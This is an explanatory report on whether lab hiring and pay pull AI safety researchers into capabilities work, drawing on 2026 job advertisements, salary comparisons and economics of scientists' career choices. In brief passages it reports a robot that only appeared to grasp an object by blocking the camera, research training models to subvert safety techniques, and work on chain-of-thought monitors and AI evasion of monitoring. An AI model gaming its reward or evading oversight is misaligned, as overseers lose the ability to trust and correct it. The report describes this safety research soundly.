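# Does competitive hiring pull researchers from AI safety work into capabilities work?

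## What would count as hiring pulling researchers out of safety work?

AI safety research tries to make AI systems behave as their makers intend and to limit the harm they can do. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies also employ people to make the models more capable. Both kinds of work require similar skills, mainly machine learning research and engineering large experiments, and few people have them. A lab that wants to improve its models' capabilities can therefore find good candidates among safety researchers, and critics say this competition pulls people out of the safety field. They make three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

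The attraction claim is that capabilities teams offer safety researchers better pay, more prestige or permission to hire more people, and that the researchers accept. Higher pay for capabilities jobs than for safety jobs of the same seniority would support the part about offers, but it would not show that anyone moved because of them. Showing that would require evidence of researchers who switched and gave the offer as their reason, or of a switching rate that rises as the pay gap widens. The claim weakens if a lab pays both groups on one scale, or if most safety researchers turn down the larger offers.

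The reassignment claim is that employers hire people for safety work and later give them other work, which requires no rival offer. The best test is a list of named people and the work each was doing a year or two later, especially after a lab has closed a safety team. The claim is supported if former members moved to product or capabilities teams at the same company, and somewhat weakened if they moved to another of its safety teams. The closure alone doesn't show which happened.

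The credential claim, which mostly concerns people early in their careers, is that they use a spell of safety research mainly to get a capabilities job. Establishing this would take evidence that a large share of safety programme graduates, not just a few, join capabilities teams, and some sign that their safety experience got them hired. Someone who already held a capabilities offer before doing any safety research would probably have gone into capabilities work anyway. What would have happened otherwise, the counterfactual, matters for all three claims and is usually the hardest part to observe.

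### Safety, capabilities and product work

Safety work is research or engineering that mainly aims to make AI systems behave as intended, or to measure and limit the harm they can do, such as studying why models deceive their users. Capabilities work is research or engineering that mainly aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply, such as looking for a cheaper way to train them. Product work is building and maintaining what a company sells, including the safeguards of a released product. Maintaining the filter on a commercial chatbot is therefore product work, even though the filter protects people.

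These definitions classify research by its aim, but not everyone accepts that aim, or anything else, can separate safety work from capabilities work. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a chess program. One common definition calls a system aligned when it does what its programmer intends. The programmer intends the chess program to win, so a version that wins more often is both more aligned and more capable.

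Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, argues that sorting research by its effects fails in practice. Important results tend to be useful in several areas, often in ways that nobody sees until the work is well under way. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard the alignment problem is. And most machine learning research, in Ngo's view, is neither alignment nor capabilities research, since it improves performance on narrow tasks and is unlikely to carry over to general ability. He calls this applications research and notes that there is so much of it that popular ratios of alignment to capabilities researchers are very misleading. Much of it is close to product work, so a safety researcher who moves to a product team has left safety work but has not necessarily started building more powerful models.

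### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard example of safety research with a large commercial effect is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and somebody has to write the rule that awards it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from tasks for which nobody knows how to write a good rule, such as scrambling an egg. A system trained on a rough substitute may score well without doing what people wanted, and they linked this difficulty to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values. Their method lets people judge the behaviour directly:

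1. The system acts, at first at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a total score, r₁ or r₂, and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first clip as exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Equal scores give 50%; a lead of one point gives about 73%.
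3. The system trains to earn high scores from the reward model, and people then compare clips of its new behaviour.

The three processes run in parallel, according to DeepMind's announcement of the method (2017). In the best-known demonstration, about 900 choices, made in less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A reward rule that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier flip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the method as a step towards safe AI and as representative of its safety team's work. It also reported a failure of the kind that worries safety researchers, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

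Five years later, OpenAI's Alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, the company's large language model at the time, which had been trained to predict the next word on a web page, not to follow a user's instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank the model's own answers. They trained GPT-3 on the examples, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gave. On tasks where an answer should use only a supplied text, the resulting models, called InstructGPT, invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, which is a gain in safety by most definitions.

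It also made the models more useful, with little additional computing. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was at that point more cost-effective than training larger models. They also warned that models that follow instructions better are easier to misuse. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

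In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same methods apart from slight differences in data collection. The bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users two months later. People disagree about how much RLHF contributed to this success. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, argued that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that safety research in general accounts for a small part of capabilities progress. A critic in the comments credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and valued the product's effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened if nobody had released the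 product.

Classifying careers raises the same difficulty. Researchers developed RLHF as safety research, and it then became a normal part of making a chatbot. A researcher who kept improving it could have moved from safety work to product work without changing employer, team or task.

### Whether the line still holds

Ryan Kidd draws the broadest conclusion from this history. He is co-executive director of MATS, a fellowship of some months that trains people for safety research jobs and has about 446 alumni. In a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that "all safety work is capabilities work". He said people compare capabilities work to an aeroplane's engine and safety work to its steering, but once the plane lands where passengers want to go, more of them board and they want a faster engine. He could imagine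 research avoiding this feedback only if it had a secret laboratory, completely trusted staff and enormous resources. He was 50-50 on whether RLHF had advanced capabilities unnecessarily, and thought someone else would have developed it before long.

Kidd is talking about where research leads, which does not mean that nobody can tell a safety job from a capabilities job. He relies on the difference himself in the same interview, when he describes the field's main strategy as building AI systems that speed up alignment research more than they speed up capabilities research.

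Others defend the distinction between safety and capabilities work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities, and published 11 unsigned replies in *Anonymous advice*. One contributor said that much of the most promising alignment work has implications for capabilities, but that capabilities work rarely has implications for alignment, and then only by accident. If that is right, a researcher who leaves safety for capabilities work will usually contribute less to safety in the new job. Another contributor found the boundary too fuzzy to guide most individual decisions, and expected useful safety ideas to come from fields that now look like capabilities research. These replies are opinions and several years old, but they disagree about whether the two kinds of work can be clearly separated,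 which any count of researchers moving between them has to assume.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides some measurements, though of tests rather than jobs. The researchers combined many models' results on standard ability tests into one capabilities score per model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Two benchmarks commonly used for alignment, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with it. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the two alignment benchmarks measured largely the same thing as the ability tests. The researchers proposed reserving the label "safety" for research goals that data can separate from general capabilities. Ngo prefers a spectrum, with scaling (training ever larger models) near the capabilities end, work on rare, worst-case failures or on a model's internal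 reasoning nearer the alignment end, and RLHF in between.

For the study of careers, classifying work by its main aim is more practical than classifying it by its effects. A team's remit, a job advertisement or a list of publications usually shows the aim, whereas a project's effects may take years to appear. Classifying by aim is still imperfect, because a lab can give a safety title to ordinary product work, and a scientist who studies neural networks out of curiosity may help safety without intending to. The employer's name is also a poor guide, since Anthropic, for example, is both a safety-focused company and a developer of frontier models. Counts of "safety researchers" are therefore imprecise, and a difference of a few people between two counts may come from classification alone.

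### Five moves that look alike

A news report that a lab has "lost" a safety researcher may refer to any of several events. The table lists them, along with a case that doesn't make the news.

| Move | Safety staff at the first employer | People in safety work overall |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher takes a capabilities job | One fewer | One fewer |
| An employer reassigns a safety researcher to capabilities or product work | One fewer | One fewer |
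| A safety researcher takes a safety job elsewhere | One fewer | No change |
| A safety researcher leaves the field | One fewer | One fewer |
| A newcomer who would have chosen safety takes other work | No change | No change, but one fewer than there would have been |

Researchers who change employers but stay in safety work don't reduce the number of safety researchers, though the move can change what research they are able to do. Kidd thinks researchers can do excellent interpretability work (the study of what happens inside a model) on models somewhat behind the frontier. He sees more reason to be where the newest models are for research on how weaker models might supervise stronger ones. Moving from a frontier lab to an outside institute may therefore hinder a researcher's work on supervision, even if they stay in safety.

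A safety researcher who retires or moves to a different industry reduces safety work without adding to capabilities work. Such departures support the claim that safety work is losing researchers, but not that capabilities teams are hiring them away.

The hardest case to detect is someone who would have entered safety work but never does, because there is no resignation to record. Sometimes the person had intended to work on safety. One contributor to 80,000 Hours recommended capabilities jobs at labs as a place to learn, but warned that people in a comfortable role with regular promotions may never get around to the central safety problems. Another described someone who joins a lab to acquire skills, makes friends among AI researchers and gradually comes to see the risk as overblown, without having heard an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Neither offered figures, but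 if the pattern is common, competitive hiring could shrink the safety field even if hardly any safety researchers resigned.

### Departures and net change

A count of departures means little without the size of the team. Ten resignations would be half of a team of 20 and a twentieth of a team of 200. It also leaves out arrivals. Over any period the number of people in safety work changes as follows:

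change = newcomers + arrivals from capabilities and product work − moves to capabilities and product work − exits from the field

Moves between safety employers do not appear, because each one subtracts a person in one place and adds the same person in another.

Suppose 200 people do safety work, 20 of them on one lab's safety team. In a year, ten members leave that team. Five join safety teams at other labs, two join an independent organization that evaluates models, one takes a capabilities job, one is reassigned to product work, and one leaves AI entirely. A headline could accurately report that the team lost half its members, but the field lost only three people. If 30 newcomers enter safety work that year and nobody else leaves, the total rises from 200 to 227.

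That growth does not rule out losses to competitive hiring. If 45 newcomers would have entered safety work had capabilities teams made less generous offers, but only 30 did, the field has lost 15 entrants to hiring, plus the researcher who took the capabilities job if the offer was the reason. Of these losses, the lab's list of leavers would include only that researcher. If the same 30 people would have entered whatever capabilities teams offered, the field has lost at most one person to competitive hiring, even though the ten departures are the same in both cases.

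## Do capabilities roles offer more pay, headcount and prestige than safety roles?

Job advertisements are partial evidence on pay, because California and New York require most employers to include a salary range. In 2026 Google DeepMind advertised the same range for a safety job and a capabilities job. OpenAI and Anthropic tended to advertise higher salaries for capabilities jobs, although some of their safety jobs paid as much. The ranges don't show what any individual negotiated, and they leave out equity (company shares), which is probably worth more than salary for many researchers.

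Discussions of pay for safety and capabilities roles often include two other pay gaps. Labs may pay more than the nonprofits that also employ safety researchers, and a few famous scientists receive offers worth tens of millions of dollars. The three gaps need separate figures because a lab could pay its own safety and capabilities staff the same and still pay both far more than a nonprofit can.

### Safety and capabilities jobs at the same lab

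The closest match is between two engineering jobs that Google DeepMind advertised in 2026, one in safety and one in capabilities. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), advertised in August, offered a base salary of $174,000 to $253,000, a target bonus of 15%, and equity. The job was on the team that studies the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. *Research Engineer, Pretraining, DeepMind* (2026), advertised in June, offered the same salary range and target bonus. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. It is capabilities work by almost any definition. At the top of the range, either engineer would earn about $291,000 in salary and target bonus.

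The safety job required three years of experience in software or machine learning, while the pretraining job required five in the narrower speciality of designing models that run efficiently. On paper, a safety engineer could therefore reach the same pay band with less experience. Pay within that band could still differ by up to $79,000, before any bonus or shares. Google DeepMind said in an April version of the pretraining advertisement that the range depends on role, level and location, and that skills and experience determine where in it a person falls.

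In January 2026, Anthropic offered a higher base salary for a capabilities role than for a safety role. Its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* posting listed $315,000 to $340,000 for running experiments on risks from powerful future models, such as training a model to subvert the company's safety techniques and measuring how well it succeeds. Its *Research Engineer, Pre-training* posting listed $340,000 to $425,000.

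Both ranges then rose. By March Anthropic was offering $350,000 to $500,000 for the alignment job, and the range was unchanged in a copy of the advertisement dated 30 June, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026). By June it was offering $350,000 to $850,000 for pretraining. The minimums were now equal, but the gap between the maximums had grown from $85,000 to $350,000.

That difference depends partly on which jobs are compared. Anthropic also offered up to $850,000 for some safety jobs. Its *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* job, on a team that looks for dangerous abilities in new models, had a range of $320,000 to $850,000. Its *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026) job, researching new ways to detect misuse of the company's AI model, Claude, had a range of $350,000 to $850,000. Some of the Safeguards Labs work is close to product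 work, since the best ideas go to the teams that protect the released product. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026), a job training the Claude models that customers use, had the same $350,000 to $500,000 range as alignment science.

Seniority may also explain some of the gap. The Safeguards Labs job was for senior staff and above, but its range started at $350,000, the same as the alignment job, which had no grade in its title. Anthropic's widest ranges may therefore cover several grades, with $850,000 available only to the most senior hires. The pretraining advertisement also listed a master's degree or doctorate among its qualifications, while the alignment advertisement listed a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience.

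The alignment range has not risen steadily either. An April 2024 advertisement for the job, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, offered $280,000 to $600,000. The upper end was $340,000 in January 2026 and $500,000 two months later. Anthropic probably changed which grades it was recruiting for, since salaries for people already on the team are unlikely to have swung that much. A comparison of safety and capabilities pay made in a single month can therefore show a gap that only reflects such a change.

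OpenAI advertised a wider mix of jobs. On the safety side, its *Researcher, Alignment Science* would research how to train models to follow users' intentions and report their own mistakes. The *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* would study whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* would work on preventing harmful actions by AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

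On the capabilities side, OpenAI's *RE/RS, Data Understanding (MM)* role involved preparing images, audio and video for large training runs, and its *Researcher, Synthetic RL* role involved reinforcement learning with artificial data and environments. Its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* role combined capabilities and product work, since it involved research to improve the models that go into ChatGPT.

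| OpenAI job | Main aim | Month in 2026 | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science | Safety | June | $250,000–445,000 |
| CoT Monitorability | Safety | August | $250,000–445,000 |
| Agent Safety | Safety | September | $380,000–500,000 |
| Synthetic RL | Capabilities | October | $295,000–445,000 |
| Post-Training | Capabilities and product | June | $295,000–555,000 |
| Data Understanding | Capabilities | June | $445,000–555,000 |

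All six jobs come with equity. The midpoints of the salary ranges average about $378,000 for the three safety jobs and about $432,000, or 14% more, for the other three. The lowest salary for Data Understanding equals the highest for Alignment Science. But the Agent Safety range starts and ends higher than the Synthetic RL range, and with only six jobs, a different choice of advertisements could change the averages considerably.

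The Agent Safety job may pay more than the other safety jobs because OpenAI wanted to hire people new to safety. It told applicants they needed no safety experience and welcomed people who had only recently come to see safety as important. Such people can usually get capabilities jobs, so a safety team that wants them has to offer close to capabilities pay.

### Salaries at METR

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI systems can do without human help and how well they can evade monitoring. It competes with AI labs for many of the same people. In May 2024, METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 and research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. By March 2026, the salary range in METR's job listing *Member of Technical Staff, Research* was $250,000 to $450,000, and METR was open to paying much more for very experienced and exceptional researchers.

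The lower end of METR's range had risen by 58% from the 2024 range for scientists, and the upper end by 23%. The upper end had risen by only 7% from the 2024 range for engineers. But METR was already willing to pay a few people lab-sized salaries two years earlier, when it offered as much as $555,000 for a management job.

METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and the job advertisements largely support this. METR's salary range for research staff is almost the same as the range for OpenAI's Alignment Science job, and it starts about where Google DeepMind's range for a safety engineer ends. The range for Anthropic's alignment job starts $100,000 higher than METR's, but the tops of the two ranges are only $50,000 apart.

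METR's benefits include insurance, long parental leave and a retirement contribution of up to 8% of salary. They do not include shares, which a nonprofit doesn't have. How much difference that makes depends on what a lab's shares are worth. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) put the total annual pay of a typical frontier lab researcher at about $1 million. This is a ballpark figure for mid-level OpenAI researchers from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports from employees, so it is much less certain than an advertised salary. It is still good enough for a rough comparison:

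| | METR research staff | OpenAI alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary, middle of the advertised range | $350,000 | $347,500 |
| Shares and bonus | None assumed | $652,500 |
| Total | $350,000 | $1,000,000 |

The METR researcher's salary is $2,500 higher, but with shares and bonus the OpenAI researcher earns almost three times as much. The $652,500 for shares and bonus is Epoch AI's estimate minus the salary, and it assumes that alignment researchers receive the same shares as other researchers at their level. Shares in a private company are also harder to spend than salary, because employees can sell them only when the company or an investor arranges a sale. Even if the OpenAI researcher counted the shares at half their stated value, the total would be about $674,000, nearly twice the METR researcher's pay.

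This gap is between employers, so it would attract a METR researcher to a lab's safety team as much as to its capabilities teams. It could explain why an independent evaluator loses staff, but not why safety work as a whole would lose researchers.

### How equity changes the gap inside a lab

Shares could narrow or widen the gap between safety and capabilities pay, depending on how a lab allocates them. The midpoint of OpenAI's pay range for Post-Training is $425,000, 22% more than the $347,500 midpoint for Alignment Science. If each researcher also received $652,500 in shares and bonus, the totals would be $1,077,500 and $1,000,000, and the gap would fall to about 8%.

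If OpenAI instead gives shares in proportion to salary, the difference stays at 22%. If managers offer larger grants to the people they most fear losing, and most of those people work on capabilities, the difference could be much greater than 22% with the same advertised salaries. Total pay could also differ at Google DeepMind despite its equal salary ranges, because its parent company, Alphabet, grants shares at its own discretion.

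Capabilities teams could therefore actually pay about the same as safety teams, or much more. The advertisements do rule out the claim that labs treat safety research as low-paid work. From March 2026 Anthropic advertised at least $350,000 for its alignment job, and later that year OpenAI offered up to $500,000 for a safety job open to people with no safety research experience.

### Exceptional offers

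In 2025, when Meta was trying to build a new research group quickly, press reports described pay packages of $100 million for leading OpenAI researchers. In May 2026, Epoch AI still called the figure "alleged". It estimated from news reports that the best-paid researchers at frontier labs earned more than $30 million that year, over ten times what most of their colleagues earned. It also thought $100 million a year might eventually not be enough.

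Epoch AI explains such pay with the economist Sherwin Rosen's account of superstars, in which a small advantage in ability produces an enormous advantage in income under two conditions. The work must reach a very large market, as a popular song does, and employers must be unable to replace one excellent person with several good ones. AI research appears to meet both conditions. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, which runs on a handful of models, so one researcher's improvement can reach all those users at once. A lab also has only enough computing power for a limited number of large experiments.

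Epoch AI illustrated the second condition with the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers barely helps because they get much the same two results, so the lab will pay a great deal for a superstar who can get the third.

Other reasons for high pay have less to do with talent. A top researcher knows the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, and may also manage a large team. Labs that believe they are in a race will pay heavily for a small improvement in their chances of winning, possibly more than the improvement is worth to society.

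Safety researchers could also meet Rosen's conditions. A better method of preventing harmful behaviour reaches every user of a model, and extra staff can't easily replace good judgement about which safety experiments to run. The arguments about the race and trade secrets apply more strongly to capabilities research, where a result can directly help a competitor build a better model. A safety method with as much commercial value as RLHF would be an exception.

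Epoch AI did not name anyone who received a Meta package, so its account does not show whether any recipient held a safety post. Its example of a superstar researcher, Noam Brown of OpenAI, is known for capabilities work on poker-playing systems and reasoning models. The offers may still affect safety researchers indirectly, by raising what they think they could earn. But packages for a few dozen famous people are a poor guide to what a capabilities team would offer an ordinary member of a safety team. The advertised ranges suggest that such a person's salary would rise by tens of thousands of dollars, but the change in shares is unknown.

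### Team growth

Like pay, headcount can attract researchers, because someone on a growing team can hire colleagues and start new projects. In the January 2026 interview quoted earlier, Ryan Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year. At that rate, at least two-thirds of its members have been there for less than a year. Kidd's work at MATS makes him well placed to know about such hiring, but also gives him an interest in showing that the jobs exist.

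A safety team can grow faster than capabilities teams in percentage terms and still be much smaller and offer fewer new jobs. Suppose a lab's safety team grows from 10 people to 30 in a year while its capabilities teams grow from 500 to 750. The safety team has grown four times as fast, and its share of the two groups' staff has risen from about 2% to 4%. But the capabilities teams have added 250 people and the safety team 20, so a researcher looking for work would find far more openings in capabilities.

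The 2026 job advertisements show that safety teams at all three labs had permission to hire. OpenAI was recruiting for at least three separate safety teams between June and September. Google DeepMind's safety team had divided into groups working on different problems, including aligning future models, controlling AI agents and building tools to speed up safety research. Anthropic described Safeguards Labs as a new team, with about three researchers for every software engineer. The advertisements don't show whether a safety manager who asks for ten new posts is as likely to get them as a capabilities manager.

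### Access to computing power

Researchers at a lab also compete for computing power. Epoch AI argues that a lab can run only a few large experiments at once. If so, a promise of computing time is a valuable part of a job offer, and even a well-paid researcher may have little to do without it.

The jobs differ in how much computing they involve. The sample projects in Anthropic's pretraining advertisement include spreading a training job over thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. Those in its alignment advertisement include writing questions that test a model's reasoning, building tools to evaluate jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and running reinforcement learning experiments with several models at once. Most of these need much less computing than a pretraining run.

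Some safety researchers do work on the largest training runs. OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitors to look for misbehaviour during its biggest reinforcement learning runs, and it wanted its new researcher to help develop monitors for those runs. But the researcher would be studying a run that exists for other purposes, and would probably have less say over it than the people training the model.

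A smaller share of computing power is not always a disadvantage, because some safety projects, such as InstructGPT, need relatively little. A fair comparison would look at how often each kind of team asks for computing power and doesn't get it, but labs do not publish these figures. OpenAI made the best-known public commitment in 2023, when it promised one safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but that team no longer exists.

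### Publication and prestige

Prestige is harder to measure than pay, and capabilities work is not clearly more prestigious in every respect. A researcher who improves ChatGPT changes a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and the scientists who get the largest offers are mostly known for making models more capable. But much of this work stays secret because publishing it would help competitors, which can limit the public credit researchers get for it.

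Safety researchers at some labs have more freedom to publish. OpenAI listed publishable research among the duties of its Alignment Science and monitoring jobs. Its advertisements for Post-Training, Synthetic RL and Data Understanding did not mention publishing results, though OpenAI counted past publications in favour of Data Understanding applicants. The duties of Anthropic's alignment job included contributing to papers, blog posts and talks, but those of its pretraining job did not. This is an advantage of the safety jobs for someone who wants an academic reputation or wants to be able to show their work to a future employer.

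Google DeepMind's advertisements show the opposite pattern. The pretraining advertisement included a general statement that the company's engineers collaborate with universities and publish papers, while the safety advertisement emphasised getting research into the company's products.

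## Do pay and prestige decide what researchers work on?

Pay affects which jobs researchers take, but nobody has measured how many people it draws from safety work into capabilities work. The evidence comes from economists who study scientists in general, surveys of people in AI and computer science, and news reports about a few famous researchers. A rival explanation is that many people who want safety jobs can't get one, and higher pay for existing safety staff would do little for those people.

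### Pay sacrifices

Some workers accept less money for a job they prefer for other reasons, and economists call the resulting pay gap a compensating differential. A safety researcher might accept lower pay because they think the work prevents harm, because they like their colleagues or because they want to publish. The extra pay that would persuade them to switch to capabilities work measures how much they value these things, and it varies from person to person.

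Suppose five safety researchers earn the same salary and could all get capabilities jobs:

| Researcher | Extra pay needed to switch | If capabilities pays $50,000 more | If it pays $100,000 more | If it pays $150,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $10,000 | Switches | Switches | Switches |
| Ben | $40,000 | Switches | Switches | Switches |
| Chloe | $80,000 | Stays | Switches | Switches |
| Dev | $200,000 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
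| Eva | $1,000,000 | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The average difference between OpenAI's advertised capabilities and safety salaries is close to $50,000. At that gap, Ana and Ben leave and the other three stay, and the gap could last for years without anyone else leaving. If it widens to $100,000, Chloe also leaves, because she was the closest to indifferent of the three. If it widens by another $50,000, nobody else leaves. The effect of a pay rise therefore depends on how many people are close to switching, which is hard to know from outside.

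The safety team must raise Chloe's pay by a little over $20,000 to keep her when the gap is $100,000. If it pays everyone on one scale, Dev and Eva get the same raise even though they would have stayed anyway, and the team spends over $60,000 a year to keep one person. A counter-offer to Chloe alone is cheaper, but her manager has to know she is thinking of leaving.

Changes other than pay can have the same effect. Suppose the gap is still $50,000, but the lab cuts the safety team's computing power, so each researcher values the job $40,000 a year less. Chloe now needs only $40,000 to switch, so she leaves even though nobody's salary has changed. A loss of prestige could do the same. An outsider would see her take a better-paid job and might wrongly conclude that she left because of a pay rise.

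### Stern's study of job offers

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tried to measure how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to do and publish their own research. Comparing the salaries of different scientists can hide this loss, because the best ones tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose an excellent biologist can choose between $120,000 with freedom to publish and $140,000 without it, while an average biologist can choose between $80,000 with it and $95,000 without. If the first takes the job with freedom and the second takes the job without, freedom appears to come with $25,000 more in pay, even though each biologist's offer with freedom was the lower one.

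Stern avoided this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one. He compared offers made to the same person, which removes differences in ability between people. Offers with more scientific freedom came with lower salaries. This was still true when he left out academic jobs, so it doesn't just reflect universities paying less than companies. But the finding depended heavily on comparing offers to the same person, as expected if differences in ability hide the link between more freedom and lower pay.

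*Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), a comment article in *Nature*, reports that industry research jobs that allow publishing can pay roughly 20% less than comparable jobs that forbid it. The article links to its evidence without naming a study, though Stern's is the usual source for estimates of this kind. Someone who accepts 20% less would need a 25% raise to reach the higher salary. If safety researchers valued their work as much as industry scientists valued publishing, the 14% pay gap in OpenAI's job advertisements would be too small to draw most of them into capabilities work.

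There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. Stern studied early-career biologists more than 20 years ago, and the freedom to publish differs from the belief that one's work prevents a catastrophe. Publications can also lead to better jobs later, so part of the pay that scientists gave up may have been an investment in their careers. And he compared the offers that employers made, which doesn't show how many scientists would have changed jobs if the pay gap had been wider.

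An average also hides large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about industry jobs that allow publishing and better-paid ones that don't. Some, like Eva in the example, were unwilling to give up publishing. But in a related survey of 1,400 junior life scientists (*The Price of Silence*), Roach and Sauermann found some who would give it up without extra pay.

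People also sort themselves into jobs that suit them. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry to academia cared more about salary and access to resources. The same sorting probably happens in safety work. When safety jobs were few and badly paid, they probably attracted mostly people like Dev and Eva. As labs raise safety salaries and recruit people with no background in the field, they may hire more people like Ana, who will leave for a slightly better offer.

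Sanders and Schneier argue that universities should pay people more equally and compete for researchers by offering intellectual freedom and public purpose. They say that very high pay rests on a myth of the lone genius, since teams do the most important scientific work. Their approach could work where the pay gap is modest. But if researchers typically give up about 20% of their pay for such benefits, it is unlikely to keep many who could earn several times as much elsewhere.

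### What researchers say they want

The most detailed survey of AI researchers' job preferences dates from before ChatGPT. For *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) emailed 2,325 people who had completed AI dissertations at leading US universities between 2014 and 2018. Only 254 (11%) completed the survey. They resembled the wider group in gender, nationality and country of employment, but their motives could still have differed from those of people who didn't respond, which could bias the results.

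Between 64% and 70% rated each of these as extremely important in a job: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, interesting technical problems, and the ability to pursue their research interests. About half gave salary the same rating, and about half gave it to social impact. Fewer rated access to computing power and data as extremely important.

Graduates' main considerations in choosing their first job after the PhD differed by nationality. Among US citizens, 41% listed salary as one of up to five main considerations and 42% listed social impact. Among international graduates working in the United States, 61% listed salary and 44% listed immigration, which no US citizen did. A researcher who needs a visa can only choose among employers that can sponsor one, whatever the pay or the subject of the work. This could keep some people out of small safety organisations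 if those organisations can't sponsor visas, although the survey did not ask about safety jobs.

Computing power may matter more to researchers now than it did when Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 US AI researchers. That survey found more concern about shortages of talent and data than about computing. But in a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Frontier labs can offer far more computing power. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), leading researchers said they cared about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach, as well as money. Axios didn't report how many researchers held each view.

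Computing power and access to the newest models are good reasons to leave a university or nonprofit for a lab, but weaker reasons to move from a lab's safety team to its capabilities teams, because safety researchers at the lab already have some of both. The size of the safety team's share could still matter, as it did to Chloe.

A more recent survey looked at people choosing their first jobs. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. They asked them to rank several considerations, where 1 is the most important:

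| Consideration | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Some of the survey's respondents worried about a practice, such as invading people's privacy, but had applied to a company with links to it. When told about those links, only 55% said they were less likely to apply there. About a fifth of those who wouldn't change their minds said the company's prestige and salaries outweighed their concerns.

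These students were not AI researchers, and the survey covered military use, working conditions, the environment, privacy and mental health, but not the risks of advanced AI. Many also feared that they wouldn't find any job, which is rarely a worry for an experienced machine learning researcher. The results may be some evidence about newcomers choosing between safety and other work, but they are weak evidence about people who have already chosen safety. None of these surveys included a question for safety researchers about what it would take for them to switch to capabilities work.

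### Mission and refusals of large offers

Anthropic tries to find out whether applicants would sacrifice pay. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), its culture interview includes a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. The company also doesn't negotiate pay.

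It is hard to know how well such a question works, since applicants can guess the preferred answer and some spend thousands of dollars on interview coaching. Axios also reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was worried that new recruits were coming for the money. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* said that the company reportedly pays more than any other lab. Joining Anthropic therefore doesn't on its own show whether a researcher came for the mission, the money or both.

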